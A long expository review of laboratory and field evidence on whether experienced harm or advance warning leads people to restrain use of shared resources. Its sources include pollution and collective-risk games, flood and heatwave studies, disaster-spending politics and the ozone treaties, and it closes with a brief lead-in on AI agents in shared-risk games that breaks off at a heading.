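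Players emitted more as the stock of pollution grew. A foresighted player has no direct reason to do this, since an extra unit does the same damage however much pollution is already there. She might do it if she and her neighbours had been treating a low stock as a sign that cooperation was working. Once the stock passed the level they had hoped to keep to, each of them would decide the effort had failed and give up, and no single player could bring the stock down again. In this situation, which economists call a greenhouse trap, accumulated harm weakens restraint.

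Shortsightedness could have the same result. A player who considered only the current round would emit the maximum of 18 units with permanent or halving pollution, but only 12 with immediate damage. By the end of the game, 19 of the 60 groups with permanent pollution averaged more than 15 units, which is more than even a selfish player would emit if she looked ahead. Shortsightedness can't fully explain such high emissions, though, because 9 of 45 groups with immediate damage also ended above 15. Some players in those groups must have been punishing others, or confused.

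### Why lasting damage might make people start lower

Egberts and colleagues found the low first-round emissions in Bologna surprising because they had expected slow harm to make people less careful from the start. The pattern appeared in the first of the four games, when players averaged 6.9 units with immediate damage and 5.7 with permanent pollution.

The Bologna finding conflicts more with the prediction made in Bonn than with the Bonn data. On the fitted lines, Bonn players facing slow harm began 0.7 points higher, but the estimate is imprecise and also compatible with a start 1.2 points lower. A difference of 1.2 points is 8% of the available range, about the same as the 7% drop in Bologna's first game. The two laboratories may therefore have found the same thing. If they did not, several differences in design could explain why.

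The way the game ended is an obvious possible explanation. In Bonn, the final deduction made the cost of each point certain, whereas in Bologna the total damage depended on how long the game lasted. A unit of permanent pollution from the first round could cost each player 0.67 tokens or, if the game lasted 25 rounds, more than 16. The chance of a game lasting that long was about one in seven. Someone who dislikes risk might emit little at first in case the game turned out to be long, and Ghidoni and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the low emissions in their delayed version. But the risk was much more obvious in their random version, and first-round emissions in that version were no lower than with immediate damage, so dislike of risk is unlikely to be the main reason.

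The Bologna players were also better prepared. The researchers told them that the group would earn most if everyone emitted 3 units, and gave them a simulator that showed the present and future results of any choice. Of the 25 people in each session, only the 20 who did best on the quiz played the main game. In Bonn, people who struggled with the control questions got hints and then played with everyone else. Better preparation could explain why lasting damage did not lead Bologna players to start higher, since they could see the future effects of their choices, but it doesn't by itself explain why they started lower.

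Before the real game, Bologna players also played 15 practice rounds against robots, where those in the permanent version could watch the damage pile up without losing any money. Their caution in round 1 may therefore reflect this practice as well as foresight, which makes the result weaker evidence against the claim that experience is needed. But if the practice did help, people can learn from a simulated harm before the real one arrives.

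Permanence may also encourage a careful start. In the immediate game, a player who pollutes heavily in round 1 can pollute less in round 2, and no harm from round 1 remains. Permanent pollution stays and brings the group closer to the point where others give up. In Bonn, even the slow harm gradually faded. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so the cause is still unknown.

### Damage that strikes the whole group

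Ghidoni and colleagues expected spirals to be worse if damage hit everyone at once, as it did in the Hamburg game. Köke and colleagues ran their sessions there in early 2014. They compared four versions of the game. In the first three, all four players faced a 50% chance of losing 20 of their 25 tokens if nobody spent 5 on protection:

- In the *chance* version, each payment lowered the probability of damage by 10 percentage points but left its size at 20.
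- The *chance with feedback* version was the same, except that players learned afterwards whether the damage would have happened with none, one, two, three or four people paying.
- In the *size* version, each payment made the damage 4 tokens smaller but left its probability at 50%.
- In the *certain* version, damage struck every period. It was 10 tokens if nobody paid, and each payment took off 2.

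In all four, a payment cost a player 5 tokens and saved each player 2 on average, or 8 for the whole group. As in the farms' dilemma, paying left the player worse off on average but the group better off. Participants played seven games, each with a 20% chance of ending after any period.

The table gives the average share of players who paid, how often damage struck, and what players did in the period after it.

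| Version | Paid, all periods | Periods with damage | Non-payers who paid next time: after damage / after none | Payers who paid again: after damage / after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 59% | 28% | 24% / 13% | 80% / 89% |
| Chance with feedback | 54% | 31% | 28% / 33% | 66% / 72% |
| Size | 38% | 48% | 17% / 19% | 61% / 73% |
| Certain | 26% | 100% | 14% / – | 54% / – |

Players cooperated least where damage struck most often. This is partly because payments prevented damage in the chance versions, but that cannot explain the low cooperation in the certain version, where damage struck every period whatever players did. More than half of the players in that version paid in the first period, but over the whole experiment only about a quarter did. Regularly experiencing harm did no more to preserve cooperation there than it had in the fast-harm groups in Bonn.

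The size version is the best test of how damage affects people's behavior, because the probability of damage was 50% however many players paid, so periods with and without damage differed only by luck. In this version, suffering damage slightly reduced restraint. Players who had paid were 12 percentage points less likely to pay again after damage than after a quiet period, while those who had not paid were about as likely to start in either case. Given that 38% of players paid on average, these figures imply that roughly 34% paid after damage and 40% after none.

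Köke and colleagues also report that non-payers start paying after damage, though the raw figures support this only in the chance version. In a statistical model that allows for how many others had paid and for lasting differences between players, damage made non-payers about 11 percentage points more likely to start in both the chance and size versions. The estimate for the version with feedback was smaller and not significant. The evidence that damage discourages people who were already paying is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads non-payers to start.

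### Judging a choice by how it turned out

Under standard theory, players had no reason to react to damage. They learned nothing new about the odds from it, and it didn't leave them noticeably poorer, since 20 tokens were worth 20 cents. A payment cost the same and protected the group equally well before and after damage. Damage could matter only if it changed what players believed about each other, and the screen already showed them how many others had paid.

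A reaction to damage would be consistent with the theory. Because the games had no fixed end, a group could in principle settle on a rule such as "everyone stops paying after damage", and nobody would gain by breaking it alone. But countless other rules would work equally well, and the theory gives no reason to expect this one.

Hindsight gives such a reason. Suppose a player in the chance version did not pay while two others did. The probability of damage was 30%, and her payment would have lowered it to 20%. Before the draw, paying 5 tokens would have saved her only 2 on average. If damage occurs, there is a one-in-three chance that paying would have prevented it and saved her 20 tokens, an average saving of almost 7. Paying then looks worthwhile in hindsight, although a selfish player should still refuse next time because the odds are the same. If no damage occurs, she has kept her 5 tokens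 and has nothing to regret.

The same hindsight discourages someone who did pay if damage strikes anyway, because it would also have struck without her 5 tokens. If the period passes quietly, she can believe that her payment helped. So after damage, hindsight pushes non-payers towards paying and payers away from it, while after a quiet period it encourages both to carry on as they were.

Players who received feedback did use this kind of information. They were about 4 percentage points less likely to pay in the next period for each payment beyond the number needed to prevent damage, and about 4 points more likely for each payment short of that number.

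Hindsight can also explain why cooperation lasted better when payments lowered the chance of damage. Such a payment sometimes turns out to have prevented a loss of 20 tokens. In the size version, a payment always leaves the player worse off, because it costs 5 tokens and saves only 4 even when damage strikes. Köke and colleagues built a model in which people gradually move towards whichever choice would have done better. It predicts that cooperation survives in the chance versions and dies out in the other two, which broadly matches the results.

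The explanation fits poorly with how payers behaved in the size version. Their payment saved each person in the group 4 tokens when damage struck and was wasted when it didn't. In hindsight, paying should have looked better after damage, but payers were more likely to stop then, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps many people follow a cruder rule, repeating whatever preceded a good result and changing whatever preceded a bad one, without working out what their choice contributed.

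Outside the laboratory, a farmer who pumped freely before the well failed may decide to be more careful, while a neighbour who had been saving water may decide that saving it was pointless. Whether the failure leads the group as a whole to use less water then depends on how many people were already holding back.

People may still find it easier to cooperate against random damage than against certain damage. *Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas* (2025) reports that risk prevented the usual decay of cooperation in a laboratory game, whether players faced it separately or together. In the size version in Hamburg, payments did fall within games, but only about half as fast as when damage was certain.

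### When the money itself comes late

Like the Bonn experiment, those in Bologna and Hamburg ruled out impatience by paying everyone at about the end of the session. In *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits*, Kölle and Lauer (2018) instead used real delays to measure impatience, and gave players no chance to learn from harm. They gave each of 248 students 20 tokens to keep or put into a common fund, which they doubled and divided equally among four people. A contribution therefore helped the group but cost the person who made it. Players did not learn what others had done until the end of the session.

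The researchers paid students by bank transfer for the tokens they kept and for their share of the fund, with each payment coming either the next day or 12 months later. Students contributed 9.6 tokens on average when both payments came the next day, 4.6 when only the fund payment was late, and 16.4 when only the payment for kept tokens was late. When both came 12 months later, they contributed 10.2, about the same as with no delay, so delay made a clear difference only when it applied to just one of the payments.

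Impatience was clearly involved. A separate task measured students' patience by having them choose between €50 the next day and larger sums a year later. More patient students contributed more than the others when the fund paid late, and less when the kept tokens paid late. When both paid at the same time, patience made no difference.

Students' expectation that others would be impatient also mattered. When benefits came late, they expected the rest of their group to give less, and they were less willing to match any given contribution. But in the 2020 version of the study, Kölle and Lauer report that people considered matching others' contributions equally appropriate whenever the benefits came.

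The researchers had to raise the return on each contributed token by 92% to bring contributions back to their normal level despite a year's delay. That corresponds to discounting the future at about 50% a year, compared with around 30% in typical studies of private choices. Kölle and Lauer also cite an experiment by Deck and Jahedi in which postponing the benefits by just two weeks cut cooperation from 63% to 45%.

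These results imply a limit to how much experiencing harm could make people hold back. Someone who has just lived through a dry summer may be convinced that the well is in danger, but saving water still costs her money now and benefits her years later. Feeling the harm might correct a mistaken belief about it without making her any more patient. Patience does seem to affect how people treat shared resources outside the laboratory. In a study by Fehr and Leibbrandt, fishermen who had made more patient choices in an experiment used gear less likely to deplete their common fishing grounds.

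## Groups warned of a catastrophe, with and without smaller losses on the way

In a collective-risk game, a group must pay in a target sum or face a stated chance of losing everything. The loss can come only after play ends, so players can't change course after feeling damage, as players in Bonn, Bologna and Hamburg could. Anyone who pays is responding to a warning. A newer version of the game adds smaller losses during play, so researchers can measure how much experiencing harm affects payments beyond the effect of the warning.

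### Why paying makes sense only above a 50% risk

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game as a small model of climate policy. Six players each receive €40. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account, which must hold €120 by the end. (Contributions in this game prevent harm, unlike the harmful contributions in Bonn.) If the group reaches the target, the players keep their remaining money. If it falls short, a random draw decides whether all six lose it. The players know the odds from the start.

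If everyone pays a fair share of €20, each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each player loses everything with probability *p* and otherwise keeps €40, so the expected amount is 40(1 − *p*). Reaching the target is better for the group when 20 > 40(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above one half. In general, this critical risk is the target divided by the group's total money, here 120/240.

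Above that risk, the game differs from the farms' dilemma, in which a selfish farm pumps no matter what its neighbours do. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues, 2024) describes two stable outcomes in which all players do the same. In one, nobody pays, and no single player can reach the €120 target with her €40. In the other, everyone pays €20. If the other five have paid €100 in total and the risk is 90%, a selfish player will add the last €20, because she then keeps her remaining €20 for certain. If she didn't pay, she would have a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. Many unequal splits that add up to exactly €120 are also stable, so players can agree that the target is worth reaching and still hope that someone else will pay for it.

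### What a warning achieved by itself

Ten groups played the 2008 game at each of three risk levels.

| Chance of losing everything after a miss | Expected earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |

Paying €20 to avoid a 10% chance of losing €40 is a bad bargain, so the failures at 10% don't show that people ignore warnings. At 90%, half the groups reached the target and the others missed it narrowly, although no player had yet lost anything. This is strong evidence against the claim that people must experience a loss before they hold back. But the warning was not enough for half the groups, even though reaching the target would have left everyone far better off.

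Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that groups almost always act together to avoid a dangerous threshold when they know where it is, even if they are unsure how bad the damage would be. When they don't know where it is, cooperation collapses. Few real warnings are as clear as one that gives the threshold's location.

A gradual harm has no threshold. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, worked out what selfish players would do if each payment lowered the risk a little. Suppose the risk falls in a straight line from 100% when nobody pays to zero when everyone pays everything. With *d* players who each start with *E*, a selfish player pays *E*/(*d* + 1). If six players each start with €40, each pays about €5.70, but the group would do best if each paid €20.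 A known threshold can therefore lead selfish people to pay more than they would to reduce a gradual harm.

This matters because much of the evidence comes from threshold games, which researchers have since also tried on AI agents. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 studies of climate cooperation and finds that threshold games were the most common type. Most of the games in the review also ask people to give money, while restraint outside the laboratory often means giving up something profitable. The review cites tentative evidence that groups find the target harder to reach when players can also take money out of the common fund.

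### When the risk changes halfway

Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the 2008 experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that had failed could learn and do better if they played again. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of repeated play, in which 286 people in Spain played one round a day for 28 days, in new groups of six each day. Each person received 100 points a day, and each group had to contribute 300 in total. If a group fell short, its players lost their remaining points for that day with a probability of 60% or 90%. Each risk applied on half the days, and some people started at 90% while the rest started at 60%.

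The critical risk is again one half, so reaching the target was worthwhile at both risk levels. Groups reached it 75% of the time at the higher risk and 48% of the time at the lower one. Average payments were about 52 points at the higher risk and 48 at the lower one. A group needed an average of 50, so this small difference decided many rounds.

These players did suffer losses, but their payments seem to have depended more on the stated risk. On the last day at 60% risk, people who had started at that level paid 46.7 points on average. The next day the risk rose to 90% and they paid 52.3, before anyone in their session had seen a result at the new level.

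Losses were also more frequent where people paid less. At 60% risk, 52% of groups missed the target, so about 31% of groups would be expected to lose their points. At 90% risk, the expected share losing them was about 22%. People therefore didn't need to lose more often to pay more, but this comparison can't show that losses have no effect, because higher payments prevented some of them.

People who had practiced for two weeks at the lower risk then reached the target 67% of the time at 90% risk, compared with 82% for people who faced that risk from the first day. The two sessions took place in different months with different people, so practice may not explain the difference.

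When the risk fell from 90% to 60%, payments declined slowly, by about a third of a point per day. Szekely and colleagues attribute the slow decline to social norms that had grown stronger under the higher risk. Players said they would pay about 34 points if most of their group paid less than 50 and thought that was enough, but 52 if most paid at least 50 and thought everyone should.

When the same team repeated the experiment with 293 new people in June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, payments dropped as soon as the risk fell, instead of declining slowly as before (Vriens, Szekely and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*). Practice at the lower risk also no longer seemed to hurt, since both sessions did about equally well when the risk was 90%.

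Groups cooperated about as much overall during the pandemic as before it, although Vriens and colleagues had expected living through a real disaster to increase cooperation. People contributed an average of 50.4 points, compared with 49.6 before the pandemic, and groups reached the target 63% of the time, compared with 62%. This is only weak evidence against the claim that experience helps, because the pandemic was a different harm from the one in the game, and groups that already averaged 50 points had no reason to contribute more.

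### Adding smaller losses on the way

*Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* (Milinski and Innocenti, 2025) tested more directly whether earlier losses help a group avoid the final one. In early 2023, 540 students at the University of Nottingham played the ten-round game with £40 each and a £120 target. Missing the target carried a 90% chance of losing everything. The instructions described the game as being about climate change, and the students knew their contributions would go towards planting trees.

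Thirty groups played the standard game. Another 60 groups also had to keep to a schedule. If a group was behind at the end of round 2, 4, 6 or 8, every member lost money, no matter how much she had paid in. In the *constant* version each member lost £1 each time, and in the *increasing* version the losses grew to £16. The last column gives the number of groups in the increasing version that missed each deadline.

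| Round | Total needed by then | Loss per player, constant | Loss per player, increasing | Groups behind, increasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £24 | £1 | £1 | 13 of 30 |
| 4 | £48 | £1 | £4 | 6 of 30 |
| 6 | £72 | £1 | £8 | 7 of 30 |
| 8 | £96 | £1 | £16 | 6 of 30 |

A group that meant to reach £120 could avoid the losses at no extra cost, because every pound paid early also counted towards the final target. Yet only 9 of 30 groups avoided every loss in the constant version, where the average player lost £1.50, and only 12 of 30 did in the increasing version, where the average player lost £6.30. Some groups may have lost count, because the screen showed each player's payments after every round but not the running total, which students had to work out with pen and paper.

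Most groups reached the final target in each of the three versions, at about the same rate. But with only 30 groups per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 35 percentage points or more, so it rules out a very large benefit from early losses but could have missed a moderate one.

### Paying before a loss or after it

The timing of payments suggests students were mostly looking ahead. A group on schedule pays £12 per round. In the constant version, average payments exceeded £12 only in rounds 2 and 6, both of which ended with a deadline, and fell right after. In the increasing version, they exceeded it in rounds 3, 4, 6 and 8. If students had mainly been learning from earlier losses, payments should have stayed up after each deadline.

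A fall in payments after a deadline doesn't mean that students had forgotten the harm. A pound paid in round 5 counted the same towards the round 6 deadline as one paid in round 6, so a careful player could wait to see what the others did.

These averages also combine groups that had just lost money with groups that had not, so they could hide a response to the loss itself. In the increasing version, 9 of the 13 groups that lost £1 in round 2 were back on schedule by round 4, after paying more than £24 in two rounds. They may have learned from the loss, but the next loss would be four times as large, which gave them a good reason to catch up anyway.

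Comparing groups that lost money with groups that didn't would not show the effect of losing money, because the losses fell on groups that were already paying less, rather than by chance as in Hamburg. Milinski and Innocenti's experiment is therefore better evidence about announced harms that are close and certain than about the effect of having suffered one.

### Players who paid little and players who covered for them

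Milinski and Innocenti attribute the result to differences between players. They call anyone who paid less than £20 over the whole game an "extortioner" and everyone else a "fair player". The term "extortioner" comes from the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson, who proved in 2012 that in some repeated games a player can claim an unfair share of the rewards and leave the other player with no better response than to give in.

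By this measure, 65 of the 180 students in the standard game were extortioners, compared with 65 in the constant version and 60 in the increasing version. How much extortioners paid also did not differ significantly between versions. So neither the prospect of losing up to £29 on the way nor the actual losses did much to reduce the number of people who paid less than their share.

The 90% risk gives other players a selfish reason to make up the difference. If two members of a group pay only £12 each, the other four can still reach the target by paying £24 each. They would each keep £16, much more than the £4 they could expect if they paid nothing and the group failed. If four members pay only £12 each, the other two must pay £36 each. They would each keep £4, so they would expect to gain nothing by making up the difference. If five pay only £12 each, the last would have to pay £60 but has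 only £40.

More than half of the fair players in the versions with early losses paid over £20, and the rest paid exactly £20. In one group in the standard game, two players paid £40 and £28 to make up for four extortioners. The group reached the target and the other players kept some of their original money, but the one who paid £40 kept none of hers, a sacrifice too large for self-interest to explain.

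*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar split in another collective-risk experiment. When players could communicate, free riders did not change their behaviour, but cooperative players coped better with the shortfalls free riders left.

The label "extortioner" implies deliberate exploitation, which the Nottingham data can't establish. The label is based only on a player's total payment, so it could also apply to someone who had misunderstood the game or given up on it. Milinski and Innocenti describe these players as unwavering because first-round payments predicted total payments, but the correlations were moderate (between 0.53 and 0.61), and the total included the first payment.

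Groups with more extortioners missed the target more often, but this part of the explanation is also partly true by definition, because a group of six can miss a £120 target only if at least one member pays less than £20. The number of extortioners stayed steady across the three versions, which is better evidence for the explanation because early losses could have reduced it.

Early losses may have changed how much the willing players paid. Among groups that overshot the target by at least £2, the average excess was £4.60 in the standard game, £6.77 in the constant version and £8.57 in the increasing version. Milinski and Innocenti think that fair players paid extra in case others paid too little. If so, the threat of early losses led people who were already paying their share to pay more.

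### Losses that use up the money for prevention

Early losses might have encouraged groups to pay while also leaving them less to pay with. In the increasing version, four groups lost so much that they could no longer reach £120. Three of them lost £29 per player and one lost £24. Even the group that lost £24 per player had only £96 left of its original £240, counting what it had already paid in. All four failed and lost everything.

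Without these losses, some of the four might have recovered. In the standard game, the average group was also behind schedule, paying less than £12 per round until round 8, yet most groups reached the target. If all four had reached it, the success rate in the increasing version would have been 13 percentage points higher. The experiment was too small to detect a benefit of that size, so the large losses may have helped some groups reach the target and prevented others from doing so.

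The objection doesn't apply to the constant version, where a group that missed every deadline lost £24 in total and still had plenty of money to reach the target. Yet groups in this version did no better than those in the standard game. But a loss of £1 from a starting sum of £40 is easy to ignore, so the experiment compared a loss that may have been too small to matter with one that could make success impossible. A fairer test would take large losses from a separate account, so that players felt them but had no less to spend on prevention.

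Outside the laboratory, damage often uses up the resources needed to prevent more. A farm that has just lost money on a failed harvest has less to spend on water-saving equipment.

### Bringing harm forward

The Nottingham results give limited support to Egberts and colleagues' proposal to make social harm more immediate. Students did respond when a harm was close, but mainly by paying just before each deadline, which did not clearly improve their chances of avoiding the catastrophe. Who faces the early harm may also matter. In an earlier game by Milinski and others, groups faced a 10% chance of loss from the midpoint onwards. *Ein Ass im Klima-Poker* (MaxPlanckForschung, 2012) reports that rich players in groups with poor members then paid much more than rich players in all-rich groups. It suggests that the threat works best on people who have a lot to lose and can easily afford to prevent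 the loss.

The early losses in Nottingham also fell equally on players who had paid and players who had not. A player who expected others to close the gap therefore had no reason to pay more, however soon the loss was due. Charging each player for their own shortfall would have given that player a reason. In the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), Milinski and Innocenti call for binding rules that limit free riding, and their paper mentions a global carbon tax. They did not test such a rule, so their results show a weakness of shared losses but not how well a personal charge would work.

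## Floods, heatwaves and the ozone layer: behaviour outside the laboratory

Students in Nottingham could lose at most £40, which the experimenters had given them. A flood can destroy a family's home, so people might learn things from a real disaster that they wouldn't learn from a small loss in a laboratory. Researchers can't assign floods at random, but they can follow the same people for years and see what changes after a flood. Most of these studies find that disasters change what people believe, and how they protect themselves, more than what they do for everyone else. In the treaties that protect the ozone layer, by contrast, states limited profitable chemicals before most people had felt any damage.

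### People in Britain after a flood or a heatwave

In *More talk, no action?*, Rüttenauer (2023) linked survey answers from 35,678 people to maps of floods in England and temperature records for the whole UK. The survey asked about climate change and everyday habits in three rounds between 2008 and 2020. People counted as exposed to a flood if water had covered at least a hectare near their neighbourhood in the previous two years, and to a heatwave if the temperature had recently reached 29°C on three days in a row.

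Rüttenauer compared each person's answers after a flood or heatwave with the same person's answers at other times. This matters because people who went through heatwaves already had greener habits beforehand. Simple comparisons between affected and unaffected people also linked extreme weather to religiosity and satisfaction with income, which the weather is very unlikely to have changed. Those links disappeared in the within-person comparisons.

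In about 80% of answers, people agreed that climate change would affect people in the UK within 30 years. A flood within 1 km raised that share by 3.6 percentage points, but there was no detectable effect when all floods within 5 km were counted. A heatwave in the past month raised it by 2.8 points, but a heatwave in the past four months had no detectable effect. Beliefs changed most among people who had been sceptical and among supporters of right-leaning parties.

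Habits did not change. The survey measured how often people did seven things, such as switching off lights, putting on more clothes instead of turning up the heating, and avoiding products with too much packaging. No estimated change was larger than 0.02 points on a five-point scale. People did not drive less or cycle more either.

Milinski and Innocenti cite a second study of British panel data, by Lohmann and Kontoleon (2023), with much the same result. It used each household's exact location to compare exposed people with similar people elsewhere. A flood within 1 km raised the same belief by 3.1 points and a heatwave raised it by 2.3, but on average neither changed reported habits. People who had lived through the heatwaves of both 2018 and 2019 did report greener habits, perhaps because of the repetition or because heavy news coverage tied those summers to climate change. Both studies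 used the same national survey, so they are not independent.

These findings count against the claim that experience helps, but few of the people studied had suffered much. In the second study, only 11 people had homes inside a flooded area, and most of the others had a near miss. Economics Observatory's *How do climate disasters affect pro-environmental behaviour?* reports that people respond much more when a disaster hits their own postcode.

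The habits are also an imperfect measure of restraint, since switching off a light saves money. A flood gives a selfish person no new reason to adopt a habit that requires a sacrifice, because one household's emissions have almost no effect on its own risk of flooding. Rüttenauer checked whether people who were less aware of how little difference one household makes responded more to extreme weather, and found no clear sign that they did.

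### Buying insurance after a flood

People respond more visibly when they can protect themselves. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked flood insurance in communities across 2,704 American counties from 1990 to 2007. The number of policies per person rose by 8% in the year of a flood, compared with the year before. The increase peaked at 9% a year later, then shrank, and was no longer detectable after nine years.

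Owners could already look up their risk on public flood maps, and most communities had long records of past floods. Insurance prices did not depend on whether a home had flooded. One more flood therefore added little information, yet more people bought insurance after it. Players in Hamburg likewise reacted to random damage. Gallagher suggests that residents forget old floods or that newcomers never learn about them. The increase in insurance faded faster in communities with growing populations, which fits the explanation about newcomers.

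Some people who buy flood insurance after a hurricane are required to. Resources' *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane* explains that households in high-risk areas must buy it if they accept federal disaster aid. In the year after a hurricane, the share of households with insurance rose by a little more than 7%, but voluntary purchases raised it by only 1.5%. The overall increase disappeared within three years.

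Gallagher also found that insurance rose in communities that had not flooded but received the same local television news as places that had. The increase was about a third as large. The aid rule is unlikely to explain it, so seeing other people's losses was enough to persuade some homeowners to buy insurance. Experience may not have had three times the effect of news, because the aid rule inflates the figure for flooded communities, and a news report may tell people less about their own risk than a flood in their street does.

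Insurance is self-protection rather than restraint, because it pays the owner after a flood but leaves everyone else's risk unchanged. A farm that insures its crops against a dry well can keep pumping, and may have less reason to stop.

### Why governments may wait for harm

Preventing disasters usually takes public money, and politicians may gain little by spending it early. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's vote share in a county by about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning, had no detectable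 effect on its vote share.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Statistical uncertainty alone puts the long-run figure anywhere from about $3 to $27, and further projects would probably achieve less than the most urgent ones did. Even the low end would justify more spending. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

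A president who wants votes therefore has a reason to wait for the disaster and then pay. Healy and Malhotra call the voters myopic, but their data suggest that voters ignored shared benefits whether they came before or after the harm. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. They did not reward collective relief, such as clearing debris, and almost all preparedness money also went to collective projects.

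People show more interest in prevention in surveys than in elections. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median person gave 48% to preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) with similar findings. Survey answers have no direct consequences for respondents, so these findings don't refute the evidence from elections, but politicians may be underestimating the support for prevention.

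In Bechtel and Mannino's American survey, people who had been through disasters did not allocate more money to preparedness than people who had not, whether exposure was measured by respondents' own reports or by official records of damage in their county. Ghasemi (2025) describes a similar pattern across countries, where greater exposure to disasters generally did not go with more support for climate policies. A short text did raise support in the American survey. It said that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. People who read it allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than people who read nothing extra, who allocated $44 million.

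So a description changed people's choices, although living through a flood apparently had not. The comparison is uneven because the description told people how well prevention works, which people don't learn from living through a flood. But it suggests that victims may fail to support prevention because they don't know what it would achieve, even if they are fully convinced of the danger.

### Disasters that focus attention

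Some disasters do prompt governments to act. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls them focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or show that worse harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. In his account, such an event gives people who already wanted a change a chance to push for it. People who expect an AI accident to lead to regulation rely on a similar idea.

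Healy and Malhotra describe how California began large-scale work on the Central Valley's weak levees only after Hurricane Katrina, though experts were already calling them a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005. In 2006, 64% of the state's voters approved a measure that provided $4.1 billion for flood control. They had not suffered Katrina's flooding themselves, and many lived far from the valley, but watching the damage seems to have persuaded them to take the existing warning seriously.

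Köke and colleagues cite field research by Sisco and others in which extreme weather had more effect on people than the forecasts issued just before it. This supports the claim that experience outweighs warning, but a storm also gives people more information than a forecast, which leaves open whether the storm will strike.

Public attention to a hazard also fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as the top concern. Part of the drop is due to the second question being narrower, but a similar pattern followed Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government expanded its work on the city's levees after that storm and planned to finish by 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still incomplete when Katrina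 struck.

Katrina was also exceptional. Across all counties, Healy and Malhotra found that disaster damage did not reliably lead to more spending on preparedness. Famous disasters that changed policy are therefore a misleading sample, and it is easy to label a disaster a focusing event only after a law has followed. The concept of a focusing event also explains little about responses to gradual harm, which may never produce a single memorable event.

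### The ozone treaties

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, destroy ozone after they drift into the upper atmosphere. They last for decades, so their harm builds up slowly and affects people everywhere, no matter who released them. Governments acted in several steps as knowledge of the harm grew.

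| Date | What happened | State of knowledge about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone | Predicted |
| 1978 | The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans | Predicted |
| March 1985 | States signed the Vienna Convention, which promised cooperation but set no limits | Predicted |
| May 1985 | British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica | Measured, with the cause in dispute |
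| September 1987 | States signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 | Measured, with the cause not yet settled |
| 1990 | States agreed to phase out those CFCs by 2000 | Measured more widely, with the cause established |

The spray-can ban is a clear case of restraint based on predicted harm. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was also a response to a forecast, but it required no country to give up anything. Governments could not agree on limits and agreed instead to keep negotiating.

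The Montreal Protocol is harder to classify. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks did not rely on the ozone hole because scientists had not yet explained it. Research flights over Antarctica found strong evidence that CFCs were to blame, but the results were announced just after the signing. Still, governments that had failed to agree on any limits in early 1985 agreed to halve CFC use two and a half years later. News of the hole probably helped, whether or not negotiators cited it.

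Anticipation of harm appears to have started the effort to protect the ozone layer, and measured harm probably strengthened it. Experienced harm played little part, since hardly anyone lived under the ozone hole and few people could have connected a skin cancer with a spray can. The case therefore refutes the claim that people must suffer a harm before they hold back. It does not show that states would have accepted deep cuts without any measurements, and the tighter limits of 1990 came after scientists had also found ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere.

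Cutting CFC use was also unusually cheap. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in most spray cans with other gases at little cost. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, so governments had few firms to regulate. The largest, DuPont, announced its support for international limits in 1986. It could hope to sell the substitutes, and worldwide rules would also bind its foreign competitors.

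The United States may not have faced a social dilemma over CFCs. American officials estimated that cutting them would prevent so many skin cancers that the country, unlike any of the four farms, would benefit even if it acted alone. Smaller countries had less to gain from their own cuts, so they had more reason to leave the work to others. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which penalised them for refusing to join before the damage reached anyone.

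## AI agents and AI advisers in shared-risk games

The negotiators in Montreal judged for themselves how seriously to take a forecast, but people now leave some choices about shared resources to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, or ask a chatbot what to do. An agent might hold back because it has predicted the harm, because it has already suffered a loss, or because it holds back regardless of the harm. When researchers varied the risk of a shared loss, most agents behaved much the same at every level of risk.

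### Agents that pay the same at every risk

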